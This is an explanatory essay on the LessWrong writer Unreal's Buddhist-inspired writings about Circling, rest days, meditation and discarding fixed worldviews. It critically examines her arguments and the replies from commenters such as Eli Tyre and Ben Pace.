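# Unreal's Buddhist-inspired writing on LessWrong about meditation, insight and knowledge

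## Who Unreal is and what she has written

Unreal is the pen name of a writer on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well and the risks of advanced AI. She also signs as Ren or Renshin. She taught and did research at CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on how to think and decide better. She then moved to MAPLE, the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, a Buddhist-inspired training centre in Vermont. In posts and comments from 2018 onwards, she has argued that nobody can rely on a worldview to give the right answer every time, that meditation exposes motives people hide from themselves, and that a trained mind can act well without holding fixed views. Many LessWrong readers disagree, and some of her clearest statements are in her replies to them.

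She borrows the forum's vocabulary even where she rejects its methods, so its history is relevant here. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded LessWrong in early March 2009, according to the EA Forum, a related site for people who want to do as much good as they can. He posted essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and arranged them in a reading order. These essays, which readers call the Sequences, treat a person's beliefs as a map and the world as the territory, and discuss how beliefs come to match the world.

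A *prior* is how likely a person thinks something is before seeing the next piece of evidence. Someone who gives rain a 30 per cent chance and then notices dark clouds should raise that estimate, and the new figure is called the posterior. The size of the increase depends partly on the prior. LessWrong writers also use "prior" loosely for any assumption a person brings to a question.

CFAR tried to turn this reading into something people could practise. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, writes in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* that CFAR tried to make parts of the Sequences accessible to people who had given up on them or would never have read them. MAPLE has quite different origins. Its founder and head teacher, Soryu Forall, trained for more than a decade in monasteries across Asia, and its residents live and meditate together on about 100 acres in northern Vermont. Unreal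 tells readers that MAPLE is not very traditional and that anyone who wants tradition should go to Asia. Writers on LessWrong dispute how much control MAPLE exerts over its residents, and *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* partly defends it.

### From church to monastery

In her September 2024 essay *A Path out of Insufficient Views*, Unreal describes her intellectual history as a series of moral philosophies, each of which she lived by until it failed her.

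She grew up Christian in the United States and took her faith seriously. In her first year of high school, a world history class introduced her to the other major religions. They overlapped so much that she concluded people had made them all and that none had a claim to universal truth. By the end of high school she was an atheist, and she went on to Caltech to study neuroscience. Science and secular humanism felt safer to her because they didn't seem like a religion, but she now thinks she had converted to another one.

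In those years she actually lived by a philosophy of personal preferences. In this view, each person had a "preference garden" to tend and was responsible for saying clearly what they wanted and then getting it. She prized independence, self-knowledge and good strategy. Experience led her to abandon this philosophy too, and for a while she had nothing to replace it.

She then found the rationality community and attended a CFAR workshop in January 2015. Right afterwards she started a weekly group to read the Sequences, which she compares to a Bible reading group. After a couple of years she moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and joined CFAR as a researcher and instructor. She says she was an odd hire who did not much share CFAR's concern with AI risk, and she doubts that she was good at contributing or collaborating.

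At CFAR she believed she had a moral duty to model the world as accurately as possible, using all her experience. That included both fast, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System 1, and slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2. The longer she worked there, the more she thought that System 1 supplied the motivation and made most of the decisions, and that System 2 was a useful add-on. She turned her attention to trauma, chakras and Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats a person as a collection of inner parts. Some people could no longer take her seriously. She left CFAR burnt out. In the 2024 essay she grants that her critics had a point, since she had let personal attachments steer her reasoning, but she thinks she was also right to doubt people who were too attached to measurement and rules of thumb.

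She cannot really explain why she went to a monastery next. That kind of place did not interest her, but CFAR had taught her to try things, and she liked the oddity of a Buddhist centre that claimed to care about threats to human survival. In her first speech to the residents, she scolded them, asking how they could claim to be improving the world without getting vastly better at modelling it. She makes fun of herself when she recalls this, because she was making no effort at the time to model the people in front of her.

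By her own count, Unreal had changed her moral philosophy at four or five, 14, about 21, 25 and 27 before she entered the monastery at 30. There she would notice that she was living by some view of life, see it fail, and drop it, and these changes came faster over years of training. The views she lists as dropped include some of her favourites from CFAR: that she was a set of inner parts, that she was System 1 and System 2, and that the thing to do was build models and cooperate. Her stated aim is Enlightenment, which she defines strictly as living in accord with what is true without ever making a mistake, and she says she has not reached it.

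Unreal wrote this history already knowing the conclusion she wanted it to reach. Had she settled happily into secular humanism, she could have arranged the same early years into a story about outgrowing religion. The essay is still good evidence that she understood the LessWrong way of thinking from the inside before she rejected it, since she had taught it for a living and argued for it to monks.

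Most of her special vocabulary also comes from her years at the monastery. She uses *worldview* loosely for a person's whole set of beliefs, gut attitudes and decision procedures. A *fixed point* is any belief or perspective that a person cannot let go of. An *ontology* is the set of categories someone uses to divide up the world. For example, a doctor may sort the people in a waiting room by illness, and a receptionist by appointment time. *Wisdom* is the absence of any fixed position. When a reader asked whether her advice to discard fixed points amounted to *non-attachment*, the Buddhist term for not clinging, Unreal agreed in *All of Unreal's Comments + Replies* that it pointed in the same direction. She also phrased the advice as "negate everything" and "say yes to everything". The point of both is presumably that a person who did either one consistently would stop favouring some views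 over others.

### Two earlier posts

Unreal was asking readers to pay attention to things they normally overlook long before the 2024 essay. On 16 February 2018 she posted *Circling*, about a form of group conversation in which people attend closely to what they experience with one another in the moment. She wrote it for people who had heard of the practice but could not get anyone to explain it. By then she had done more than 400 hours of Circling and tried all the main schools. She warns early in the post that words will give readers only a limited understanding, and compares describing Circling to explaining *Toy Story* to someone who has never seen a film.

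Usually four to twelve people sit in a circle, though there can be as few as two or more than fifty. They often start by stating some agreements, such as "Own your experience". A facilitator keeps time and otherwise takes part like everyone else. In an "organic" circle, the group starts with no goal and sees where its attention goes. In a "birthday" circle, everyone focuses on one person and tries to imagine being that person, while also noticing what it is like to try.

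Her argument that this is relevant to rationality rests on a small demonstration. Partway through the post, she tells her readers that she feels afraid and imagines they will get bored or start judging her. She points out that in a real circle she could ask the others whether this was happening. Her fear contains an assumption about them, and their answer would be evidence about whether it is true. She can ask without first working out exactly what the assumption was. She adds that asking while she still feels the fear opens up the parts of her that can change their minds.

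Unreal wants readers to notice fear and what it predicts. She also wants them to notice bodily signals, down to the tiniest flinch of discomfort, and to treat these as signs of something even before they know what. She counts the mind's defences as signals too. During circles, she has fallen asleep, lost track of sentences and become aggressively bored, and she thinks the useful skill is catching these reactions as they happen. She doesn't ask people to accept whatever the group offers, and argues that someone in touch with these signals is better able to call bullshit.

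She pairs circling with more formal exercises, including a CFAR technique for resolving inner conflicts. Such an exercise might uncover a hidden belief, such as her example that nobody can understand her and that they would not want to if they could. A circle then lets her test the belief against how people respond to her. The test is weak because those present have agreed to be attentive and open, so a kind reception is poor evidence of how colleagues or strangers would behave.

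Unreal herself lists dangers of Circling. People can get hooked on the feeling of connection, a circle can make a false belief vivid enough to stick, and a poor facilitator can do real harm to someone who opens up. She is also modest about the evidence. She asks why anyone should think Circling is real, given that it has not taken over the world, and answers that she doesn't know, except that it is real in her "inside view" (her own direct judgement).

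The post drew 277 comments, some of them critical. One reader said it tripped many "cult flags", and another feared that friends would come to treat such intimacy as compulsory. Unreal replied that she saw no contradiction between these warnings and her post, because circles contain humans, who bring status games and ulterior motives with them. According to LessWrong's short entry on Circling, many members think the evidence is too thin to justify the admiration the practice gets. One reviewer called the post the best written explanation available, but thought a printed version would need to include some of the critical comments.

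*Rest Days vs Recovery Days*, from 19 March 2019, had a much easier reception. It began as a comment on an EA Forum thread about burnout. In a second comment there, Unreal recalls that at CFAR she had tried not to separate work from life. She went to the office at weekends, did much of her best work late at night, and was on duty most of the time at workshops. Later she limited her shifts, started saying no, and rediscovered the Sabbath more or less by accident.

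Unreal defines a Recovery Day as one when a person is too depleted to do much besides sleep, binge on television or scroll through a phone. Such days are fine to take, but nobody comes out of them refreshed. Video games about optimising some system are a trap she knows well, because they feel like leisure but the player is still solving problems, only easier ones than at work. A Rest Day requires some energy at the start. The person has no obligations, isn't on call, and does whatever they feel like at each moment. One sign that Unreal has enough energy for a Rest Day is a sudden wish to cook, which she rarely has.

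Here the reader mostly has to notice feelings in the stomach. To choose a meal, Unreal runs through the possible foods and holds the image or feel of each one "next to" her stomach, waiting for something like "nah" or "yes that". Checking with her mouth sometimes gives a different result, because it responds to flavour rather than to whether the food would be a proper meal. She picks activities the same way. The method derives from Focusing, a technique for attending to bodily feelings. She would not use it to buy a house or plan a party.

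She warns that someone who writes too many rules for a Rest Day may never find out what they want in the moment, which is the only place she thinks rest can happen. But she also warns that without any rules, they may decide that they really do feel like answering email, and a few weeks later be working on every Rest Day.

Readers found this one useful. One wrote that when a day off left them tired, they now told themselves it had been a recovery day and the next would be more restful, and that this often turned out to be true. Another, replying to the original comment, had reached the same distinction independently, with the names almost reversed. Unreal later decided she had named the two kinds badly and suggested "Zombie Days" for the first. Two people reaching the same idea separately is some evidence for it, though only people who recognise themselves in a post like this tend to comment.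 Anyone can also test the idea in a weekend, which isn't true of most of her later claims.

### The texts, and what kind of support they give

Unreal's later subjects are harder to try at home. In 2022 Anna Salamon published *Comment reply*, on why CFAR had got less far than people hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems. Unreal answered in the comments, blaming egregores, large social entities that behave as if they had motives of their own. Two years later came the essay about insufficient views, with a long argument underneath it. These are the main dated texts:

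| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2018 | *Circling* | A group practice for noticing experience |
| 15 March 2019 | *Active Curiosity vs Open Curiosity* | Pursuing an answer, as against asking and waiting |
| 19 March 2019 | *Rest Days vs Recovery Days* | Days that refresh and days that do not |
| 2022 | Comment on *Comment reply* | What held CFAR back |
| 24 September 2024 | *A Path out of Insufficient Views*, and her replies below it | Dropping all fixed views |

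Many of her other comments, on religion, MAPLE and her own motives, belong to no single post.

Unreal supports her claims with arguments, first-person reports and observations of institutions. She argues, for instance, that when belief systems compete, the one that best coordinates people will win whether or not it is true. A reader can check that argument step by step without knowing anything about her. She also reports that she relies on views less than she used to and makes fewer mistakes. A reader has to take her word for this, or perhaps test it through years of practice. She has worked or lived in two of the institutions she describes, so she knows details an outsider would miss, but her strong reasons for leaving or staying may bias her account.

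None of these texts reports a controlled study comparing the errors of people assigned to meditate with those of people who weren't, and Unreal does not claim otherwise. When a reader asked how she knew that no worldview could give the best answer in every circumstance, she credited her own practice and insight, along with teachings from "someone who knows".

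## The argument that no worldview is good enough

Besides practice and teaching, Unreal has an argument for her conviction that every worldview fails. In *A Path out of Insufficient Views* she scatters it among episodes from her life. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Worldviews compete, and those that get people to cooperate will spread, whether or not they are true.
2. Unreal has lived by several worldviews, religious and secular, and each one failed her.
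3. No worldview will give the best answer in every circumstance, and more computation would not fix this.
4. Advanced AI could destroy all life, so people now need answers that are right every single time.
5. People should therefore discard every fixed point, including their priors and posteriors, their sense of self, and the distinction between map and territory.
6. Only then should they build models, or AI.

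Fear connects the worry about AI to the advice about fixed points. Unreal thinks that people who rely on a fixed position hope and fear more, which makes them more open to reward and punishment. She also thinks that reward and punishment don't track the truth. She asks who could build an AI from a mind that is afraid of death or unwilling to admit defeat. The AIs of 2024 seemed to her entirely subject to reward and punishment, so she did not expect them to escape the problem by themselves.

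Unreal limits her advice. She thinks most people can stop revising their worldview as long as it works for them, and most don't need to aim for Enlightenment. She has not freed herself from fixed views, and she warns that anyone who tries to do so without a teacher could "go nuts". She thinks models have a place, although they "cannot hold the truth anywhere in them". In the comments, she calls structure a stepping stone, because when delusion is what people have to work with, they have to use it to escape delusion.

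One reader worried that people whose views change easily cannot be ethical, since they have no principles to keep them steady under pressure. Unreal agreed. In the essay she calls a mind "compromised" if it changes its answers for convenience, or under pain or the threat of death. She told the reader to make better views and use ethical ones, but added that even robust principles can give way in extreme circumstances, and that a path out of views altogether is more reliable. She is not a relativist, since she insists that there is a Truth and that it can be described, though she cannot yet fully see it.

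### Coordination and truth

Unreal's main example of coordination is Christian doctrine. Christians disagree about the Trinity, about whether to read the Bible literally, and about whether faith is enough without good works. When enough people agree on an answer, they can declare themselves a group, collect resources and send out missionaries. The group that grows largest has found something people can unite around, whether or not it is true. She calls this game theory, but she doesn't define any players or payoffs, and the reasoning is closer to natural selection.

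Unreal allows that a belief can be both true and good at coordinating people, but she thinks this is uncommon, and that success might even be a sign that a belief is less true. Her argument doesn't support that last claim. If truth made no difference to which beliefs spread, popularity would be no evidence either way. Popularity counts against a belief only if falsehood helps beliefs spread. Sometimes it probably does, for instance when a false belief flatters the people who share it. In other cases, false beliefs put a group at a disadvantage. When comparing religions with modern institutions, Unreal says that Catholicism could never have gathered the intelligence to invent a nuclear weapon. But inventing one required correct physics, so the worldview that won that contest had to be right about atoms.

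She also expects "meta", or more general, views to become dominant over time because they can coordinate more people. She considers Protestantism more meta than Catholicism, and science "pretty meta" too. Two readers asked what "meta" meant, but Unreal never defined it. One of the readers guessed that every specific belief gives somebody a reason to object, so a group should hold as few beliefs as it can while still having something to unite around.

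Another reader took the selection story further than she does and asked why anyone should assume that truth exists. This reader argued that in Venice in the 1300s, any belief except Catholicism would soon have destroyed the people who held it. Someone answered that some beliefs predict observations better than others, which is different from being popular. The sceptic replied that a person who believes everything will happen is right every time. That is true, but such a belief can't help the person make decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella.

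### Better categories

The bluntest objection to the claim that every worldview falls short was that it "sounds like a skill issue". The reader who made it had often seen people choose an ontology without working to discover a good one, and then conclude that the world is hopelessly complex. For example, representing a neural network as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, may require a ridiculously large tree, but much of that complexity comes from the choice of a tree. On this view, Unreal's failed worldviews show only that she had not yet found the right one.

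Other readers defended her conclusion, though not her method. One pointed out that some things, such as human language, need a huge model whatever categories people use. This reader predicted that nobody would ever compress enwik9, a billion bytes of Wikipedia text used in a compression contest, to less than 8 per cent of its size without losing information. The reader also wished for a better way to tell a hard subject from a lack of skill than having many people spend years on it.

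Another defender argued that people's problems involve themselves and one another, and that people partly create themselves as they go, so some questions will always lack an answer. To see how this could happen, suppose someone always does the opposite of what they are told they will do. If a computer announces that they will order tea, they order coffee. No announced prediction about their order can be right, however fast the computer. This example supports Unreal's claim about computation better than anything she says for it, but it shows only that some questions have no correct announced answer, which is no reason to stop predicting other things, such as the weather.

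Unreal accepted the idea of discovering an ontology, but only if the person first drops all fixed priors and makes direct contact with reality. Insight then emerges, and the person can construct whatever ontology is most beneficial. She added that even this ontology would not work in the end. A reader objected that direct access to reality sounds like a metaphysical claim, and that the Buddha generally played down such claims. Unreal replied that she didn't know how else to phrase it and did not want to contradict interdependent origination, the Buddhist teaching that everything arises in dependence on other things. Direct contact is hard to reconcile with that teaching, because a moment of insight presumably also depends on other things, such as the person's senses and training.

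### Answers in zero time

In the comments on the essay, a reader questioned the claim that more computation would not help, asking why a worldview couldn't compute the best answer to any question about what to do, to any finite degree of precision. Unreal replied that she meant the correct answer every time, not one that is good enough, and that an answer even a fraction of a second late is too late. By that standard, the answer must take zero time, which rules out computation.

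Eli Tyre, who had written Unreal a testimonial about how she had changed since 2015, told her that this sounded either nonsensical or impossible. At their fastest, people take about 150 to 200 milliseconds to press a button after seeing a cue. The signal needs 50 to 80 milliseconds just to travel from the retina to the visual cortex. He then tried a more generous reading, in which she wanted no delay between experiencing an event and responding to it. But the brain would still have to recognise the image and signal the muscles, which would need time to contract. He also doubted that there is a single moment of experience from which to measure the delay, because the brain seems to smooth over impressions that arrive at slightly different times.

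Tyre's best point is that any response that depends on the situation requires computation, because something has to take in the situation and produce the response. Only a response that never varies could avoid this. He imagined a rock with "don't worry, be happy" painted on it. This advice is available instantly, and it would be perfect if it were right for every possible situation.

Unreal told him he was getting close. She said worldviews can never be fast enough, so the goal is to drop them all, including the idea of "fast enough". When he argued that no response can be immediate in a physical universe, she answered that the physical universe is itself a worldview. She said perception and consciousness must be dropped too, after which neurons and response times can still "operate" as normal, but the person doesn't need them. She thought they were nearing the point where talking would no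 longer help. She did not answer the next comment, which asked what was wrong with a delay of 200 milliseconds and why anyone should change what they were already doing to get rid of it.

The question needed an answer, because if the neurons carry on as normal, a person with no worldview also presses the button at least 150 milliseconds late and so fails the same test. If the correct answer is something other than what the person does, it isn't clear what someone loses by keeping a worldview and acting well a moment later. The standard also has little to do with the danger that made right answers urgent, since people usually have far longer than 200 milliseconds to decide whether to train or release an AI system.

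Unreal may be describing a more ordinary problem, such as when someone is so busy composing a clever reply that they miss the next thing a friend says. Meditation might help with that, but this person needs only a shorter delay, and Unreal rejects any delay at all.

### From imperfect views to none

A reader who wasn't sure what Unreal was claiming responded to some possible meanings. The reader agreed that no set of beliefs perfectly captures reality and that people shouldn't get attached to their beliefs, and thought that even rationalists were much too attached to theirs. But if she meant that no belief is truer or more useful than another, the reader disagreed.

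The LessWrong post *My attempt to explain Looking, insight meditation, and enlightenment in non-mysterious terms* supports the point about attachment. It describes "cognitive fusion", in which a person cannot step back from a feeling and experiences everything according to its logic. An angry person in this state can't question the anger, and an ashamed one takes it as literally true that they are a horrible person. Stepping back from such a feeling should improve their judgement. But the post also describes how fusion can help. Someone in the path of a speeding car should get out of the way, not ponder how the brain constructs the feeling of danger. This is awkward for Unreal's argument, because the fast response comes from a view the person does not stop to question.

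Someone could agree with all this and still keep their views. Unreal mentions that, after her philosophy of preferences collapsed, another kind of person would have patched it together with other philosophies and used each where it worked. She says she didn't do this, but she doesn't argue against it. *Should rationalists be spiritual / Spirituality as overcoming delusion* presents a similar idea from Rob Burbea, who taught meditation. People stuck with one way of seeing something may take it for the only reality, and by trying many ways they can discover that none of them is. The same discussion compares this to reading many history cranks, whose theories are all convincing but can't all be true. Elsewhere in her comments, Unreal says that learning to enter and exit different worldviews has served her far better than trying to fit everything into one.

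In the 2024 discussion she went further. When a reader asked whether "discard" meant loosening a concept or rooting it out, Unreal said that people should first remove the fixedness and then let go of the ontology itself, gently, like unclenching a hand. She compared concepts to a video of a waterfall and said it is better to look at the waterfall directly, where the concept only gets in the way. That may be good advice for someone who just wants to see the waterfall, but someone canoeing upstream of it needs the concept to understand the danger.

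The argument's largest leap is from the claim that every worldview fails somewhere to the claim that people would make fewer mistakes without one. The first claim shows only that nobody should trust a single worldview everywhere. Every map has errors, but that is no reason to think a walker would do better without one. Unreal therefore needs some other source of right answers for people without a worldview. Her candidate is wisdom, which she says she experiences. Ben Pace, another commenter, repeatedly tried to restate what she meant by it, but never to her satisfaction. So the last part of the argument depends on her report of her own experience after all.

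A reader who was releasing their own fixed points through meditation would probably have accepted a weaker claim. Another reader compared the process to removing bad data and retraining a model, in the hope of finding better ontologies. In this version, people let go of views to get better ones and can check whether the new ones work.

### Whether letting go is one more view

One commenter extended the argument about coordination in a way Unreal had not expected. If belief systems win by uniting people, and each added belief puts somebody off, the cleverest strategy would be a belief system whose members deny that it is one. They would share a dogma that there is no dogma, perform rituals of having no rituals, and obey leaders who deny that they lead. The commenter concluded that this basically described science. Unreal was delighted and agreed that science is the best cult because it so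 convincingly denies being one, but she also thought people should appreciate the good it has done. The commenter then said the passage had originally ended with "Buddhism" rather than "science".

The commenter argued that leaving one system usually means entering another. Many people escape the system their parents gave them, and some later escape the one they rebelled into. A person who notices this pattern might decide never to get attached to any system again, but that decision is a system too. The commenter had no solution and granted that such accusations are not always true, but added that people can have priors without being aware of them. Nearly everyone believes they see reality as it is, so one person's belief that she does should be very weak evidence for anyone else. Unreal did not reply to this version of the argument.

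She did reply to a gentler form of the objection. A sympathetic reader suggested that every ontology restricts thought but also contains useful patterns, and that people who keep dissolving their structures will come back with more of those patterns integrated. Unreal rewrote this to say that patterns are useful "if and only if" people use them to release all patterns, and that coming back into structure is a return to delusion. The reader would have accepted "especially" in place of "if and only if", and guessed that Unreal had become fixed on the process of letting go.

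Unreal answered that letting go is safer to fix on than other things because it eventually lets go of itself, and so has an "expiration date". Even so, she said, no process is really safe to fix on. The idea is coherent, since a smoker can follow a programme for quitting and drop it once it has worked. But she has not reached the end of the process herself, so she can't report from experience that it expires.

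She also told this reader that her position is "logically sound" even for people who can't confirm it by experience, because, she said, structure opposes flow. But logic doesn't require this, and structure can help flow, as banks do for a river. Her reply also seems to conflict with the essay's advice to find truth first and then build. Perhaps she means that people may build models afterwards as long as that was never their purpose in letting go, but she doesn't explain how they could do so without returning to structure.

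### Soup kitchens and deadlines

A reader who was considering a monastery, but also thought they could found a useful startup, asked Unreal how she thought about having an impact. She answered that "truly beneficial impact is only possible with Awakening", and that even stream entry, the first stage of awakening in Buddhism, is not enough. She added that people shouldn't sit idle until then, but that they would be choosing by what they like and dislike, which only creates bigger problems.

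Someone objected that a person who worked in a soup kitchen for ten years and never meditated would have helped to feed hundreds or thousands of people, while a person who spent those years meditating would have fed none. The objector said that awakening might lead somebody to do useful things, but the impact comes from the useful things, and people can do them without seeing clearly. Unreal replied that this objection came from a materialist, consequentialist worldview, which she does not accept and which she blames for massive suffering. The objector answered that her worldview was evil if it implied that letting people starve was as beneficial as feeding them.

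Unreal had not said that it was fine to starve people, but she had not explained what benefit is or why a meal given by an unawakened cook doesn't count as one. Calling the objection a worldview doesn't answer it, because Christians and Buddhists also feed the hungry, and many of them are neither materialists nor consequentialists. Elsewhere, Unreal praises religious institutions for their humanitarian aid, though few of the people who hand it out can be awakened in her strict sense. She could have defended more easily the weaker claim that people who deceive themselves often do harm while trying to help.

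A different critic thought that Buddhism makes people less useful because it teaches them to avoid suffering by dismantling their motives, and some then stop trying to do things. This critic had never heard of anyone who could credibly attribute an impressive achievement to Buddhism, but admitted that other cherished systems might not meet that standard either. One reply was that the criticism fits some strands of Buddhism better than others, and perhaps Theravada best. Another commenter used to burn out all the time and said that Buddhist training had ended the pattern. This presumably lets them do more, though it is a single case.

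Even readers who accepted much of the essay doubted that enlightenment should come before work on the risks of AI, because there may not be time. Another reader replied that a lack of time doesn't change what is necessary. Many people claim that attempts to make AI safe are doomed unless someone first figures out some particular thing, and this reader wanted to know whether any of those claims were true.

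The reply's logic is right: a shortage of time doesn't make enlightenment any less necessary. But Unreal has not shown that safe AI requires enlightened people, and the time available still matters to someone deciding what to do. Suppose there is too little time for anyone to become enlightened. If safe AI requires enlightenment, both meditation and ordinary safety work will fail. If it doesn't, ordinary work might succeed. So this person should do the ordinary work, or try to slow AI down until there is time for something better. Enlightenment probably takes a long time, since years of training had not been enough for Unreal.

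## What she reports from meditation, and whether readers could check it

Unreal says that because of her training, she can catch a hidden motive in herself while she is speaking, and something other than intuition or reasoning now guides her decisions. She also passes on her teacher's reasons for doubting what people perceive.

### Senses that evolved for survival

In 2022 Unreal summarised a talk her teacher had given about AI. He placed four kinds of process on a single spectrum: artificial intelligence, culture, thoughts and emotions, and sense perception. Each has a function, but that function need not be finding the truth. The senses, for example, evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Unreal calls them "not aligned", a phrase AI researchers use for a system that pursues something other than what people want from it. She asks why people believe the results of AI,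 and then why they believe their culture, thoughts and feelings.

This is partly right. A hiker who jumps away from a stick that looks like a snake loses almost nothing, but one who ignores a real snake may die, so natural selection should produce animals that raise many false alarms about snakes. But a monkey that misjudges the distance to the next branch will fall, so selection should also produce animals that judge distances well. Because the senses evolved for survival, people should expect them to be wrong in some cases and accurate in others, and they have to look at each case to find out which.

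They also have to use their senses to find the errors. Two lines of the same length look unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A ruler shows that the lines are equal, but somebody has to look at the ruler to read it. If nobody could trust perception at all, the ruler would be useless, and so would the fossils and experiments that support the theory of evolution. Meditation would be unreliable too, because attention and the feeling of insight depend on the same evolved brain.

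In 2022 Unreal concluded only that people may need to investigate more deeply to work out what they can trust. Her argument supports that conclusion, but not her later advice to drop perception altogether.

### Changing a motive mid-question

Unreal's report about motives comes from an October 2023 discussion of gossip. Another commenter had argued that people should be free to ask about an acquaintance just to understand the world better. Unreal thought people should at least be honest with themselves about why they ask.

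Unreal says she tries to stay aware of her motivation before and while acting. She can generally tell when she wants to avoid something, get away with something or deceive someone. In conversation, she notices when she is talking for the sake of talking or didn't quite mean what she just said. She especially looks out for motives that people tend to miss in themselves, such as fear, hatred and the wish to hurt someone.

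Sometimes she notices halfway through a question that her reason for asking it isn't good, and by the end of the question she has a better one. She compares this to changing stance in a martial art, which leaves her better balanced for the rest of the conversation. She doesn't do it by telling herself that she now wants to help.

The other commenter shared her goal but doubted that people can change their motives just by deciding to. Someone might start asking about a colleague's divorce out of nosiness, then resolve to ask out of kindness. Their questions may stay the same, and some of the nosiness may remain. They might find it hard to tell a new motive from a more flattering description of the old one.

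Unreal also has no way to count the motives she fails to notice. In the same discussion, she complained that Ben Pace had dismissed her by linking to an essay about how easily people get strong evidence. Pace explained that he had meant the opposite, that she might well have strong evidence and her confidence could be justified. Unreal was embarrassed, corrected her comment and, to her credit, said publicly that the mistake reflected something about her state of mind around the subject. But she found the error because Pace explained himself, and her habit of watching her motives had not prevented it.

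*Insight meditation, enlightenment, what's that all about?* proposes a theory of how meditation could improve this kind of self-knowledge. When a person repeatedly attends to a pattern in consciousness, neurons strengthen the pattern and build connections to the lower-level circuits that produce it, which makes information already in the brain available to awareness. The training works best with feedback. Focusing on the breath can provide this, because meditators can tell when their attention has wandered.

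Meditators get no such feedback about their motives. If a meditator looks inward and finds fear, it may have been driving them all along, or the looking may have strengthened a faint feeling that had little influence. Vaniver, a LessWrong writer certified to lead Circling groups, was more hopeful about Circling than about meditation because other people in a circle can point out what someone has missed. Another reader thought this advantage was small, since a person still has to rely on their own experience to take in what the others tell them.

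An experimenter could avoid some of these difficulties by secretly giving people a reason to favour one answer and checking whether experienced meditators notice the bias more often than others. Unreal relies on her own practice rather than on studies of this kind, and she guesses that most people could develop the same skill with some effort.

### Wisdom and tennis

Unreal's boldest report is that wisdom isn't based in System 1, System 2 or any process at all. She says that it can use either system skilfully, but that more intelligence or better intuition would not improve it. She values her mind and wouldn't choose to be less smart, but she thinks intelligence creates problems that wisdom resolves.

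This mostly tells readers what wisdom is not. Her comparison with *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a book about learning the sport, is more informative. At first, a player has to practise the right movement deliberately, and it feels awkward. Later the player realises that it is more natural than the old one, and that they had been tense and crooked before. Unreal thinks moral training works the same way. People begin with rules and principles that go against their habits. Eventually, having unlearned something and with less to hold on to than before, they discover that the mind "naturally wishes to do good".

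Unreal says the body is not naturally inclined to sit around eating potato chips, and that people can find this out by feeling what it does to them. Yet plenty of people feel strongly inclined to do it every evening. She could reply that this is a craving and so not natural, and she does say that by "natural" she means something deeper than biology. But if she counts an inclination as natural only when it is good for people, then natural inclinations are good by definition.

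A tennis player who has used a bad grip for years will find it natural, but learns that it is bad by losing points. Unreal has no comparable check. Repetition can make almost anything feel easy, so if kindness now takes her less effort, that is a good result of her training, but it doesn't show that her mind was kind underneath all along.

### Pace tries to say it back

Pace tried to restate her view, starting with her remark that she relies on views less than she used to. He took this to mean that she now relied less on explicit theory to guide her actions, and thought the same was true of him, since he made many important decisions quickly and was surprised at how little thought he gave them. He knew people who reasoned about whether to take a snack break, and thought they would become stronger by trusting System 1. But he did not believe that anyone could act well without a lot of deliberate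 reflection on the decisions that confused them.

Unreal told him that she did not mean this, because she considered both systems unreliable. She asked whether anyone could repeat back what she was saying without adding or subtracting anything. One reader suggested that the aim was to judge which system suits each situation and to combine the two fluidly, but she said that was not the aim.

Pace then tried a second time, describing this as an attempt to pass her Ideological Turing Test, which meant stating her view so well that she would accept it as her own. He wrote that people learn a skill by following rigid structures, and later let them go and do what comes naturally. Some get stuck, like musicians who always practise with a metronome, or people who can't make a career decision without a spreadsheet. He asked her to score this summary from 1 to 10.

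She gave Pace's first paragraph 3 out of 10 and the rest 2 out of 10. She objected that practice does not make the right action natural, because it was more natural to begin with and people fail to realise this until they have practised. She said various people had tried to restate her claim and missed it each time, which suggested to her "an active blind spot" or a refusal to look straight at it. She didn't think the problem was hers, though she granted that what she meant was notoriously hard to point at. To pass, Pace would have to include her statements about what wisdom is not and her call to discard all fixed views.

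He tried again, writing that becoming good means backing out of unhealthy habits, and that a person who does so feels less friction. But he still couldn't tell what the person was approaching. Perhaps people start out well and pick up bad habits, or perhaps they reach a good state for the first time through practice. He complained that she kept telling him what it wasn't without telling him what it was, and that she was talking down to him, as if she were a wise teacher and he a particularly dense student.

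Unreal apologised for coming across that way and said she was blunt because she found it more respectful. She added that she was trying to speak more or less literally and had used only one metaphor. She did not score Pace's new attempt. Pace answered that her language was metaphorical and roundabout. She had compared a person to a banana tree, which someone can keep peeling without finding anything at the centre. Restating that felt to him like answering a riddle, whereas anyone can repeat that London is the capital of England.

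If only one student in a class can't restate a theorem, that student has probably misunderstood it, but if nobody can, the teacher should suspect the explanation. Unreal's readers might share a blind spot, since many of them learned to think in similar ways, but an unclear explanation would produce the same failures. Pace made progress when she told him something definite, that the right action had been more natural all along, and he worked the point into his next attempt.

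Her condition for passing made the test less useful, because someone could meet it by copying out her sentences without understanding any of them. A better test would be to apply her view to a new case. For instance, someone could explain how, when a friend asks for a loan, a person guided by wisdom would act differently from a person with ordinary good judgement.

None of this shows that the experience she describes is imaginary. An experience that is hard to put into words can still have effects that outsiders can check. For example, someone who is colour-blind can't tell a red card from a green one, however the difference is described, but they can see that other people who sort the cards independently end up with the same piles.

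Claybrough, in *Jonathan Claybrough's Shortform*, wonders whether insight from meditation makes people lose the ability to communicate in their old ontologies, and whether he should worry about his own practice. He had been rereading a LessWrong discussion of kensho, a Zen term for a glimpse of awakening. Unreal still seems to have this ability, since she uses terms like "prior" and "System 1" comfortably, even when telling people to discard what they refer to. A lack of patience may be more of a problem for her. When another commenter tried to explain a spiritual distinction to LessWrong readers, she thanked them and said she didn't seem to have the patience to do this there.

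### Whether her word is evidence

Readers who can't grasp what wisdom is might still ask whether it works. Unreal says that she makes fewer mistakes and sins less, and she cites Eli Tyre's testimonial that hers might be the most dramatic change he had ever seen in an adult. A commenter in the kensho discussion had distinguished several possible doubts about such stories: the benefits may be smaller than the speaker believes, something else may have caused them, or the explanation of how they came about may be wrong.

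Tyre's testimonial helps most with the first doubt. He could compare her with the person she was in 2015, and he was willing to disagree with her, arguing hard against her claim that right answers take zero time. But a person can change dramatically without making fewer mistakes. The testimonial also doesn't show what caused the change, since between 2015 and 2024 Unreal left a job that had burnt her out and got nine years older.

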